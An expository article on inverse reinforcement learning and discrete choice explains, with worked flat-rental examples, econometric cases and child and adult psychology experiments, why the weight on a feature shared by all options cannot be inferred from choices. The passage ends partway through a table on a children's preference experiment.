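# Inverse reinforcement learning when every option shares a feature: why some preferences cannot be inferred from choices

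## How preferences are inferred from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function assigns numerical scores to states of the world, with higher scores where the agent gets more of what it wants. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the scores and a machine learns by trial and error how to collect a high total. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem for computer science, but economists had already spent years studying a closely related problem called discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives some typical cases: a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst studies which coupons customers redeem, and a health researcher looks at doctors' treatment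 decisions. A choice shows only how the chosen option compares with the others on offer, so it cannot show how the agent values a feature they all share.

### From a choice to a weight

A tenant views two flats. Flat A costs €900 a month and gets two hours of direct sun a day. Flat B costs €1,000 and gets five. She takes B. If nothing else about the flats matters to her and she took the one she liked better, then three more hours of sun are worth at least €100 a month to her.

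Flats A and B form the option set: all the options the agent could have chosen on that occasion. Rent and sun are features, meaning measurable properties of an option that may matter to the agent. A weight is the number saying how much one unit of a feature adds to utility, which is the score of an option in a single choice. (For decisions in sequence the usual word is reward.) The standard assumption is that utility is linear in the features:

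u = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the list of an option's features and w is the list of their weights. With rent in hundreds of euros and sun in hours, flat A has φ = (9, 2) and flat B has φ = (10, 5). The observer knows these numbers and wants to infer w. A feature can be a nonlinear function of something measurable, such as the square root of the floor area, so linearity is less restrictive than it seems.

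### Two assumptions about the chooser

An observer can infer weights from choices only by assuming something about how weights lead to choices. The simpler assumption is that the agent always picks the option with the highest utility, so each choice gives an inequality. Taking B over A means 10w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 9w₁ + 2w₂, or w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 0. Suppose the same tenant later chooses flat C, at €1,000 with three hours of sun, over flat D, at €1,200 with six. That gives −2w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 0. If the observer sets the weight on rent at −1, so that one unit of utility is worth €100 a month, the two inequalities put w₂ between one third and two thirds, which means an hour of sun is worth between about €33 and €67 a month to her. More choices can narrow this range.

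This assumption is a problem because people are inconsistent. If the tenant takes B over A one week and A over B the next, the only weights that fit both choices are those that give the two flats equal value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same difficulty in data on many people. Individuals in the same observed situation typically choose differently, and a model in which everyone takes the single best action cannot account for this.

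Softmax choice is the usual repair. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(option i) = exp(uᵢ) / (sum of exp(uⱼ) over all options j in the set)

The agent is more likely to choose better options, but no option has probability zero, so an observed choice no longer rules out any weights. For a given set of weights, the choice has a likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with those weights would have made it. If the noise on different occasions is independent, the observer multiplies the likelihoods of the choices. With the weight on rent kept at −1, the tenant's two choices give the following.

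| Weight on an hour of sun | Probability of B from {A, B} | Probability of C from {C, D} | Both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The best-fitting weight is 0.5, or €50 an hour, in the middle of the earlier range, but the others are still possible. The rent weight of −1 now means more than it did before, because under softmax the size of the weights also determines how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At −1, a tenant offered two flats that differ only by €100 in rent takes the cheaper one 73 per cent of the time.

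The formula has more than one justification. Economists assume that the agent always takes the best option, but that each option carries a bonus or penalty that only the agent sees. If these hidden terms follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the observed choices match softmax exactly. Much of the IRL literature assumes instead that the agent is rewarded for varying its behaviour. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the two assumptions predict the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell which one holds. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), attribute the randomness to the agent's limited skill. They multiply the value of each action by a number α before taking the exponential, and a higher α expresses more confidence in the agent's ability to choose well.

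### Decisions in sequence

Much behaviour is a series of choices, each of which affects the next. A driver who turns left reaches a different junction, with different turnings to choose from. The standard model of such behaviour is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the junctions), a set of actions (the turnings), the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls an MDP without its reward function an environment.

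Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives after one step and about 3.5 if it arrives after ten. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the expected feature count of a policy as how much of each feature the agent can expect to accumulate by following it. If reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature counts. A driver deciding how to drive therefore chooses among policies much as the tenant chose among flats, except that the features are minutes in traffic and kilometres of hill instead of rent and sun.

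Softmax also applies here, with the driver's probability of taking a turning depending on its long-run value, meaning the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever follows. One widely used method for fitting the weights starts from a guess, works out the softmax policy those weights imply, and compares the feature counts that policy would produce with the real driver's. If the real driver accumulates more scenery, the method raises the weight on scenery. It stops when the counts match, which Rawat and Rust show is also the point of maximum likelihood. They report that an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing. The largest published application they know of, in Google Maps, fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

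### The original problem and the all-zero reward

Russell's problem, as Ramachandran and Amir report it, is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised a narrower version, in which the observer knows one fixed environment, sees optimal behaviour in it, and must find the reward functions under which that behaviour is optimal. Most of the work that followed also left out the "variety of circumstances", which is an important omission.

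Ng and Russell's central result describes all the solutions at once. Write the rewards of the states as a list R. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, let Pₐ be the table for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The part (I − γP)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the observed policy. The condition therefore compares where the policy leads next with where action a would have led, and requires that the policy never lead somewhere worse on average. These are linear inequalities in R, the same kind of constraint that the tenant's choices put on w.

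If R is zero everywhere, both sides of the inequality are zero, so the condition holds for any policy in any environment. An agent with this reward gains nothing from any state, so whatever it does is optimal. In the tenant example, weights of zero on both rent and sun satisfy both inequalities, and the observer ruled them out only by setting the weight on rent at −1. Amin and Singh point out that experimenting with more environments does not help, because an agent with the same reward in every state could have behaved exactly as the real one did in all of them. The all-zero reward has since become the stock example of the difficulty, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, uses it to show why behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants.

 

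Under softmax, choices can provide evidence against the all-zero reward. A tenant with zero weights would be equally likely to choose either of two flats, so a steady preference for one is evidence against zero weights. But ruling out the all-zero reward still leaves more than one candidate. Ramachandran and Amir describe an environment of four states in which the best action from one state leads back to it with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The agent may be trying to reach any of these three states, and they count at least three reasonable kinds of reward function that fit. Ng and Russell responded to this ambiguity by preferring the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That is a sensible convention for selecting one answer, but it adds no evidence about the agent.

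### Too little data, or the wrong data

An observer can fail to learn a weight because it has seen too few choices, or because choices of that kind could never reveal the weight. More choices reduce the first kind of uncertainty. Suppose many tenants with identical weights choose between flats A and B by softmax, and in the long run 62 per cent take B. After 100 tenants the observer knows this share to within about five percentage points, and after 10,000 to within about half a point.

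Even knowing the share exactly gives only one equation, w₁ + 3w₂ = 0.5. Weights of −1 on rent and 0.5 on sun satisfy it. So do weights of 0.5 and 0, which describe tenants who enjoy paying rent and do not notice the sun. More choices between A and B would not distinguish these two sets of weights, but choices between C and D would. If 62 per cent of tenants take C, then −2w₁ − 3w₂ = 0.5, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are −1 and 0.5.

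A weight or reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under the stated assumptions about how the agent chooses. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow the candidates but leave more than one. Changing the kind of data or the assumptions can change whether a weight or reward function is identifiable.

The literature does not always separate the ambiguity caused by limited data from the ambiguity that remains when the whole policy is known. Arora and Doshi trace the ambiguity of IRL to the fact that the input is "usually a finite and small set of trajectories (or a policy)". The policy case deserves more weight than they give it, because a whole policy already contains everything that endless observation in that environment could supply, and Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits even then. Under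 softmax, counting the unknowns shows why. A town with ten junctions and three turnings at each has thirty rewards, one for each turning at each junction. The driver's policy contains only twenty free numbers, because the three probabilities at a junction must add up to one. Even if the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, no amount of driving data can determine all thirty rewards.

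### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

An observer who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour does not need to infer a reward function. Behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) covers alongside IRL, directly learns which action the expert takes in each state. Rawat and Rust note that even within IRL, matching the expert's feature counts is enough for imitation, even if the inferred reward weights are wrong.

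Recovering the reward is useful because it should still apply when the environment changes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives this as the motivation for the field, since knowing the rewards makes it possible to forecast behaviour under different conditions. Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated what car owners wanted and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

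The accuracy of such forecasts depends on the reward function. Reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment, even if they differ only by potential-based shaping. The tenants who enjoy paying rent and the tenants who like sun both choose flat B 62 per cent of the time. If both groups choose between flat A and an identical flat that costs €100 more, the tenants who enjoy paying rent choose the more expensive one 62 per cent of the time, and those who like sun choose it 27 per cent of the time.

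## Why a feature shared by every option leaves no evidence

Choices between a second pair of flats distinguished the tenant who likes sun from the tenant who enjoys paying rent, because the trade-off rate between rent and sun differed across the two pairs. If a feature is the same in every flat on offer, the tenant never has to trade it against anything, so its weight stays unknown however many choices the observer collects.

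Suppose the tenant is choosing between two new flats, A and B. Flat A scores 3 for light on a five-point scale and costs €1,000 a month. Flat B scores 1 and costs €600. Both have running water. Their features, in the order light, rent in hundreds of euros, and running water (1 if present), are (3, 10, 1) for A and (1, 6, 1) for B. Running water is a shared feature, meaning one that has the same value in every option of an option set. The tenant's weights are 1 on light and −0.3 on rent, and the observer wants to find w₃, her weight on running water.

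### The shared amount cancels

The utilities of the two flats are

u(A) = 3 − 0.3 × 10 + w₃ = w₃

u(B) = 1 − 0.3 × 6 + w₃ = w₃ − 0.8

A tenant who always takes the best option takes A, which is ahead by 0.8 whatever w₃ is. Water adds the same amount to both flats, so it cannot change their order. Under softmax choice it drops out as well:

P(A) = exp(w₃) / [exp(w₃) + exp(w₃ − 0.8)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.8)] = 0.69

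The second step divides top and bottom by exp(w₃), and the weight disappears.

| Weight on running water | Utility of A | Utility of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −5.8 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.69 |

The tenant in the bottom row would pay nearly €1,700 a month extra to have running water, and the tenant in the top row would pay as much to be rid of it. A million choices between A and B would let us estimate the 0.69 very precisely, but they would not show which tenant made them, because all three tenants produce the same 0.69.

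The same cancellation happens with any number of options. If feature k has the value c in every option, it multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by exp(c·wₖ), and this factor cancels from the numerator and denominator.

The result also holds without softmax. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys a wider class of models, in which the hidden bonuses and penalties need not follow the Gumbel distribution. An option is chosen if its lead in utility over each rival is larger than the rival's advantage in these hidden terms. Adding the same amount to every utility leaves those leads unchanged, so it changes no choice probability, whatever the distribution of the hidden terms, as long as the shared feature does not affect that distribution.

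One of McFadden's models also lets weights differ from person to person. He imagines people choosing between a pony and a bicycle, then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour and trim. People choose between the pony and a bicycle largely by their tastes for animals or machines, but those tastes tend to cancel out when they choose between the two bicycles. In his formula for two options, a shared feature drops out of both the average difference in utility and the variance of that difference across people. Choices between bicycles therefore cannot show how much people like machines on average, or how much they disagree about them.

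### A likelihood with no slope

The same result appears when an observer fits weights by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood of a single choice is the logarithm of its softmax probability:

log P(i) = w·φᵢ − log(sum of exp(w·φⱼ) over all options j)

Its derivative with respect to the weight on feature k is

φᵢₖ − (sum of P(j)φⱼₖ over all options j)

This derivative is the amount of the feature in the chosen option minus the average amount predicted by the current weights. With the weights above, the predicted average for light is 0.69 × 3 + 0.31 × 1 = 2.38. If the tenant takes A, the derivative is 3 − 2.38 = 0.62, which raises the estimated weight on light. If she takes B, it is 1 − 2.38 = −1.38, which lowers the estimate. For running water, the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0 either way, so a program that fits weights by gradient ascent on the likelihood will leave the weight on water at its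 starting value.

Fisher information is the average of the squared derivative over the choices the agent might make. It measures how well a choice distinguishes nearby values of a weight. For light it is 0.69 × 0.62² + 0.31 × 1.38², or about 0.86. If light were the only unknown weight, the standard error of the estimate after n choices would be about 1/√(0.86n), which is 0.11 after 100 choices and 0.011 after 10,000. For running water the Fisher information is zero, so the standard error is infinite regardless of the number of choices.

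The derivative of the likelihood with respect to the weight on running water is zero at every value, so the likelihood is flat and the weight is unidentifiable. Zero information at only one value would not prove this. If a choice depended on the cube of some weight, the information would be zero where the weight is zero, but unlimited choices would still reveal the weight.

Before collecting any data, an observer can tell that the weight on a shared feature cannot be inferred from choices. As McFadden notes, the curvature of the softmax log-likelihood depends only on the option sets and the weights, not on which options people chose. For a shared feature, this curvature is zero at any weights.

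### Several features at once

The choice between A and B gives positive Fisher information about the weight on light and about the weight on rent, but one pair of flats is not enough to determine both weights, as the earlier tenant's choices showed.

Under softmax, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals their difference in utility. Unlimited choices between A and B therefore give one exact equation:

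2w₁ + 4w₂ + 0w₃ = 0.8

The numbers on the left are the feature differences between the flats. A set of n options gives n − 1 such equations, one comparing each other option with a reference option, and the choice of reference doesn't matter. The feature differences from all the observed option sets form the rows of a matrix M. Unlimited data are then equivalent to the equations Mw = b, where b is the list of log odds.

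If a change v in the weights satisfies Mv = 0, then w and w + v give the same choice probabilities in every observed option set. We call such a v a silent direction, which is not a standard term. The silent directions make up the null space of M.

When A and B are the only options, M is the single row (2, 4, 0). One silent direction is (0, 0, 1), which changes only the weight on water. Another is (−2, 1, 0), which lowers the weight on light by two for every unit it adds to the weight on rent. Adding 0.3 times this direction changes the weight on light from 1 to 0.4 and the weight on rent from −0.3 to 0, but the probability of choosing A stays at 69 per cent.

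The tenant also chooses between flat C, with light 3 and a rent of €800, and flat D, with light 2 and a rent of €700. Both have running water. The tenant takes C with probability 0.67, which corresponds to a difference in utility of 0.7.

| Row of M | Light | Rent | Running water | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C minus D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Both equations hold only if the weight on light is 1 and the weight on rent is −0.3, while w₃ can take any value. M has rank 2, meaning that its rows supply two independent equations, but there are three weights. All the weights are identifiable exactly when the rank equals the number of features, a condition called full column rank. McFadden cites the corresponding condition from least-squares regression for a model with two options and normally distributed noise.

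A thousand more pairs of flats with running water would add a thousand rows, all with a zero in the third column, and the rank would stay at 2. Only a pair in which one flat lacks water could put a different number there. A new pair also leaves the rank unchanged if it repeats an earlier trade-off. For example, flats that differ by one point of light and €200 in rent give the row (1, 2, 0), which is half of the first row.

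After the second pair, the observer knows the weights on light and rent exactly but still knows nothing about the weight on water. A weight is identifiable if no silent direction changes it, and the only silent directions left are multiples of (0, 0, 1), which change only the weight on water.

### What the rank condition assumes

The condition applies at a fixed softmax scale. If the observer does not know how consistently the tenant chooses, doubling all her weights and doubling the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Betancourt (2026) treats this as a second redundancy, separate from the one that arises when every utility rises by the same amount. Rescaling does not change the ratios of weights, so a point of light is worth about €333 a month to the tenant on any scale. The ratio between the weights on water and rent still cannot be inferred,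 because every option shares the water feature and its weight cancels out of the choice probabilities.

If a tenant always takes the best option, full column rank is necessary but not sufficient to identify her weights. Her choices give only inequalities, which a range of weights usually satisfies.

In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) calls parameter values observationally equivalent if they could have produced the same data under the same assumptions. Together these values form the sharp identification region, which in the example is the line (1, −0.3, w₃), with w₃ free.

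An analyst can always get a single answer by setting w₃ to zero or by leaving water out of the model. The model will fit just as well and forecast choices among flats with water just as accurately. But the zero is a convention, so it isn't evidence that the tenant is indifferent to water. Molinari quotes Koopmans and Reiersøl, who warned econometricians in 1950 to resist the temptation to specify a model so that the parameters of interest can be identified.

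Software may not flag the problem. Betancourt simulated 1,000 choices by six agents among nine options and fitted a model in which all the utilities could shift together and the overall scale was also free. The choices barely constrained any individual utility, and an arbitrary prior kept the estimates within bounds. When Betancourt fixed the utility of one option at zero and the scale of one agent at one, the same choices strongly constrained everything else. The first model had still passed all the standard numerical checks, because the computer had explored the posterior properly, which is what they test. To find out whether the data can determine the weights, the analyst needs to look at M.

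### Features that vary and still leave no evidence

A feature can vary widely across a dataset and still leave no evidence of how much the chooser values it, if it never varies within an option set. Suppose the tenant first rents in a port, where every flat on offer is one kilometre from the sea, and later in an inland town, where every flat is 100 kilometres from it. Distance from the sea varies between the two option sets, but the differences within each are zero, so the whole distance column of M is zero. An analyst can learn from her choices how she trades light against rent in each town, but not whether she prefers to live near the sea. An analyst who checks only that each feature varies somewhere in the dataset would overlook this.

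Two features that always vary together cause a different problem. Suppose that in a town without lifts, each extra floor adds one flight of stairs and raises the view score by one point. Neither feature is shared, so neither column of M is zero, but the two columns are identical. The observer can therefore learn only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is −0.2, the tenant may value the view at 0.5 and the stairs at −0.7, or she may be indifferent to the view and value the stairs at −0.2. The silent direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum is enough to predict choices among flats without lifts. But once a landlord installs a lift, each extra floor is worth 0.5 to the first tenant and nothing to the second.

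Features are more often strongly correlated than perfectly coincident. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) used IRL to infer how much weight simulated agents gave to different values when choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations among the values made the weights harder to learn. In such cases M still has full rank, so more choices help the observer identify the weights, but progress can be very slow. If a lift separates view from stairs in only one pair of flats out of a hundred, the observer needs roughly a hundred times as many choices to tell the two weights apart as when every pair separates them.

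A feature that no option has, such as a sauna, is a shared feature whose value is zero. The algebra is the same as for running water. In practice an absent feature is easier to miss, because an observer who has never seen a flat with a sauna may not list saunas as a feature. M then has no column for saunas. The rank condition covers only the listed features, so M can have full rank even if the tenant has a strong preference about saunas that her choices have never reflected.

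### When a shared feature changes the value of another

The cancellation depends on each feature adding a separate amount to utility. Suppose instead that a bath is worth more to the tenant the longer the water runs each day. The observer can allow for this by measuring water as the fraction of the day it runs and adding a feature equal to bath multiplied by water. The tenant's weight is 0.2 on a bath and 0.6 on the product.

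Suppose a renter chooses between two flats in one building that are identical except that one has a bath. If the building has water all day, the bath adds 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 to utility, and she takes that flat with probability 0.69. In a building with water for half the day, a bath adds 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.62. The two flats in each building share the same water supply, but it still affects her choice because it changes how much the bath is worth to her. An observer can recover both the 0.2 and the 0.6 by comparing her choices in the two buildings.

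The observer has learned how much water improves a bath, but not how much the tenant wants water for drinking or cooking, because the weight on water itself still cancels within each building. Even the effect on baths can be learned only because the water supply varies between occasions. If every building had water all day, the product would equal the bath feature in every flat, and the observer would know only that the weights on the bath and the product add up to 0.8.

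### The same result in econometrics

Economists call softmax choice with linear utility "conditional logit", following McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (working paper 1972, published 1974). They ran into the problem of shared features early because their data usually describe the chooser as well as the options. A traveller's income, for example, is the same whether she takes the train or the plane, so it is a feature shared by all her options.

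The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* uses data on 2,779 travellers between Toronto and Montreal in 1989, each of whom could go by train, plane, bus or car. Cost differs between the four options, but income and trip distance differ only between travellers. If income had a single weight, it would cancel out when the model takes differences in utility. The usual solution is to give income a separate weight for each mode of transport, but only the differences between these weights are identifiable, so the chapter sets the weight for the train to zero and estimates the other three relative to it. The data can therefore show whether richer travellers favour flying over the train more than poorer travellers do, but not whether they gain more utility from travelling.

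McFadden's survey contains the same step for two options. If a personal trait c has weight β₁ in one option and β₂ in the other, only (β₁ − β₂)c remains, so the analyst has to add a convention, such as requiring the two weights to sum to zero.

A personal trait can also enter the model by changing the weight on a feature that does vary between options. In a simple formula in Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis*, personal characteristics appear only multiplied by features of the options. Income multiplied by fare, for example, differs between the train and the plane, so researchers can use the data to test whether richer travellers mind high fares less. Market researchers often leave personal traits out because they do not vary across the options, according to *Incorporating demographics into discrete choice analyses*. The paper describes this as a weakness of choice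 experiments, which have not helped much in identifying the audience for a product.

### Do people ignore what their options share?

The argument so far relies on choice models that real people may not fit. *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* (Breitmoser, 2020) derives one of these models, conditional logit, from a short list of conditions on observable choices. One condition is translation invariance: adding the same amount of a feature to every option leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. This is an assumption about behaviour, so an experiment could refute it.

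Breitmoser also assumes that for every feature, some option set contains two options that differ only in that feature. This guarantees full column rank, because each feature then has a row of M in which only its entry is nonzero. The assumption is stronger than identification requires. No two of flats A, B, C and D differ only in light or only in rent, yet the observer could still work out both weights. Running water doesn't meet even the weaker rank condition, because every flat has it.

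Researchers can test translation invariance by varying the show-up fee, the fixed payment that participants in an experiment receive whatever they choose. Suppose a participant can do a long task for €9 or a short one for €4, values money by its square root, and counts the extra time as a loss of 0.8. With no fee, the long task is ahead by √9 − √4 − 0.8 = 0.2, and under softmax the participant chooses it 55 per cent of the time. With a fee of €16, the difference is √25 − √20 − 0.8, or about −0.27, and the share falls to 43 per cent. The fee is the same for both tasks but changes how often the participant chooses each, so an observer who varied it could learn how quickly extra money loses value for this participant. Breitmoser knew of no study that had tested translation invariance directly, but took neuroeconomic findings, which suggest that the brain adapts its scale of value to the range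 of available options, as indirect evidence for it.

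## How people judge what a choice reveals

Translation invariance is an assumption about how people choose. People also infer what others want from their choices. Psychology studies have found that in simple tasks, adults and young children mostly discount features that all the options share when they make these inferences. But adults sometimes infer a preference from behaviour that the person had no choice about.

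### The rule of non-common effects

In 1965 the social psychologists Jones and Davis published a theory of correspondent inference, which describes how observers infer what a person is like from what that person does. As Jones and Harris (1967) restate it, an inference is correspondent to the extent that it describes the behaviour and the person in similar terms. For example, an observer who sees a man help a stranger makes a correspondent inference if she concludes that he is helpful, but not if she concludes that his employer told him to do it.

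Jones and Davis called the consequences of an option its effects, which correspond to features in IRL. Their rule of non-common effects is that observers learn most from effects that the chosen option does not share with the rejected ones. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch. One box has an aubergine sandwich and a cookie, another has turkey and cake, and the third has tuna and an apple. If Alice takes the first, she may have wanted the aubergine, the cookie or both. If every box had a cookie, the cookie could not explain her choice, so an observer could be more confident that she likes aubergine but would learn nothing about whether she likes cookies.

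Newtson ran the first experimental test in 1974. According to Jern and colleagues, his participants read about two people who could each spend Friday night babysitting for a professor, going to the beach with fraternity brothers, or filling in for a friend at the library. Both people babysat. In one version, the first person had two possible reasons to babysit, to ingratiate himself with the professor and to get some studying done, while the second had only the first reason. Participants judged the second person to be more ingratiating. They also inferred a stronger preference when the rejected options had more effects of their own.

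These two tendencies can conflict. Suppose Lee chooses a bag with candies X and A over the bags {B, C} and {D, E}, while Rachel chooses a bag with only X over {C} and {E}. Lee gave up more candies, but Rachel has fewer possible reasons for her choice. The theory does not settle who likes X more. Newtson's participants judged that the person in Rachel's position had the stronger preference. Jern and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment online with candy, using 160 people across eight conditions.

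A softmax model of choice predicts the same answer. If an observer knows nothing about either person's tastes, each person is equally likely to take any of the three bags. If X is as good as a candy can be, neither of Rachel's other bags can beat it, so she is quite likely to take it. Lee could like X just as much and still take another bag, because A might be poor while B and C are both good. Rachel's choice is therefore slightly stronger evidence of liking X than Lee's.

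Newtson varied how many effects the options did not share. His results support the reasoning behind the rule, but he did not directly test what people conclude about an effect that every option has.

### Working backwards from a choice

Jern and colleagues propose that people infer preferences much as an IRL program does, which they call inverse decision-making. Their model combines linear utility and softmax choice with Bayes's rule:

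P(weights | choice) = P(choice | weights) × P(weights) / P(choice)

P(weights) is the prior, the observer's probabilities before seeing the choice. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probabilities afterwards. P(choice) is the average probability of the choice over all the weights the prior allows. If someone takes four candies over one, the choice was likely whatever their tastes were, so the posterior stays close to the prior.

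Researchers gave 85 undergraduates 47 cards, each showing a choice among one to five options. Coloured rectangles represented different candies, and the chosen option always contained candy X. The cards differed in how many other candies came with X, how many options the person had rejected, and what those options contained, including whether they contained X. One group of 43 participants ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a preference for X, and could rank cards equally. For the other 42, the rectangles represented electric shocks to different parts of the body, and participants ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a tolerance for shock X.

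The researchers compared four ways of predicting the order. Two used all of Bayes's rule, ranking cards by either the posterior average utility of X or the posterior probability that X has the highest utility. The other two used only part of the rule. One ranked cards by the probability of the choice if X were the favourite, and the other by 1/P(choice), which measures how surprising the choice was overall. The table gives the values of all four measures in a simplified case where each candy has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4.

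| Choice | Average utility of X | Probability X is highest | Probability of choice if X is highest | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, X} over {B, X} | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| {A, X} over {B} | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| {X} over {A} | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| {X} over {A} and {B} | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 3.00 |

Before any choice, the average utility of X is 1.40 and the probability that X has the highest utility, counting ties, is 0.62. The first choice leaves both numbers unchanged because X is in both bags and cancels out. The two partial measures, the probability of the choice and its surprise, are poor guides to the preference for X. The probability of the choice is highest for {A, X} over {B}, even though the person may have wanted A or just more candy. Surprise is the same for the first and third choices, although only the third is evidence about X.

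The next table shows how well each measure matched the participants' average order on the 47 cards. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

| Measure | Candy | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability X is highest | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Probability of choice if X is highest | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| Surprise | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Eight of the cards had several options, all of which included X. Another five had only one option. None of these thirteen cards provides evidence about X, and both groups gave them the thirteen lowest average ranks.

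Participants still distinguished among the thirteen cards. In the candy group, the single-option cards had average ranks between 4.2 and 6.3, and the shared-X cards between 10.3 and 12.3, whereas ranking by the average utility of X would tie all thirteen at 7. A participant who put the single-option cards in a bottom group and the shared-X cards in a group just above it would have given them ranks of 3 and 9.5, fairly close to the averages. Jern and colleagues suggest that the single-option cards stood out because they obviously involved no choice. Some participants may also have taken a shared candy as slight evidence of a preference. We cannot tell from the rankings which explanation is right, because they show only which cards people thought were weaker evidence.

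The good fit doesn't show that people have softmax in mind either. The researchers also tried a linear rule, in which an option's probability of being chosen is its share of the total utility. Shared features do not cancel under this rule. Two options with utilities of 3 and 1 have probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent, but adding 2 to each utility changes these to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. The linear rule's predictions still correlated at 0.96 with the candy rankings, although they did worse on shocks, at 0.71. The low ranks of the shared-X cards are therefore better evidence than the overall correlation that people discount shared features.

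### Why counting chosen features fails

A simpler learner would count the features of the chosen options and ignore the rejected ones. Suppose every flat in a town is on a noisy road, and a tenant chooses 100 times between a flat with a balcony and one without. She takes the balcony 70 times. The learner counts 100 noisy roads and 70 balconies, and wrongly concludes that she likes noise more than balconies. Observing more of her choices only makes this conclusion look better supported.

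Looking at the rejected flats corrects this. All 100 are also on noisy roads, but only 30 have balconies. The difference between chosen and rejected flats is 40 for balconies and zero for noise, so the choices are evidence that she likes balconies, but not of how she feels about noise.

The counting learner also fails to describe how participants ranked the cards. X appears once in the chosen option on all 47 cards, so the learner would rank them equally. It could give X less credit when other candies came with it, but it would still treat taking X alone when nothing else was on offer the same as taking X alone over a bag of four other candies. Participants ranked the first near the bottom and the second at the top.

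Jern and colleagues tested a more capable alternative that predicted the rankings from ten cues, such as the number of rejected options and whether X was in all of them. They fitted a weight for each cue on some of the cards and tested the predictions on others. The average correlation was 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for inverse decision-making on the same cards. But in the shock analysis, a single cue fitted to each participant's own rankings beat inverse decision-making for 21 of the 39 people. Some people may use rules of thumb, especially when all the outcomes are bad.

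Preschoolers can also do better than counting choices when they infer a preference. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) report an experiment by Hu and colleagues with 31 children aged 44 to 63 months. A puppet chose toy A over toy C all five times, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet chose B more often in total, but 86 per cent of the children inferred that it preferred A.

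### The box with only one kind of toy

Researchers have also shown children choices in which all the options were the same. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet that took five toys of one kind, such as red discs, from a box. In one condition the box held only red discs. In the others, red discs made up 50 or 18 per cent of the toys, and the rest were of another kind, such as blue flowers. Each child then saw a red disc, a blue flower and a new toy, and picked the one they thought Squirrel liked. The experimenter repeated the procedure with different toys, so each child could pick the target toy, the kind Squirrel had taken, up to twice.

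| Share of target toys in the box | Average number of target picks, out of 2 | Probability that random draws give five targets |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 1 |
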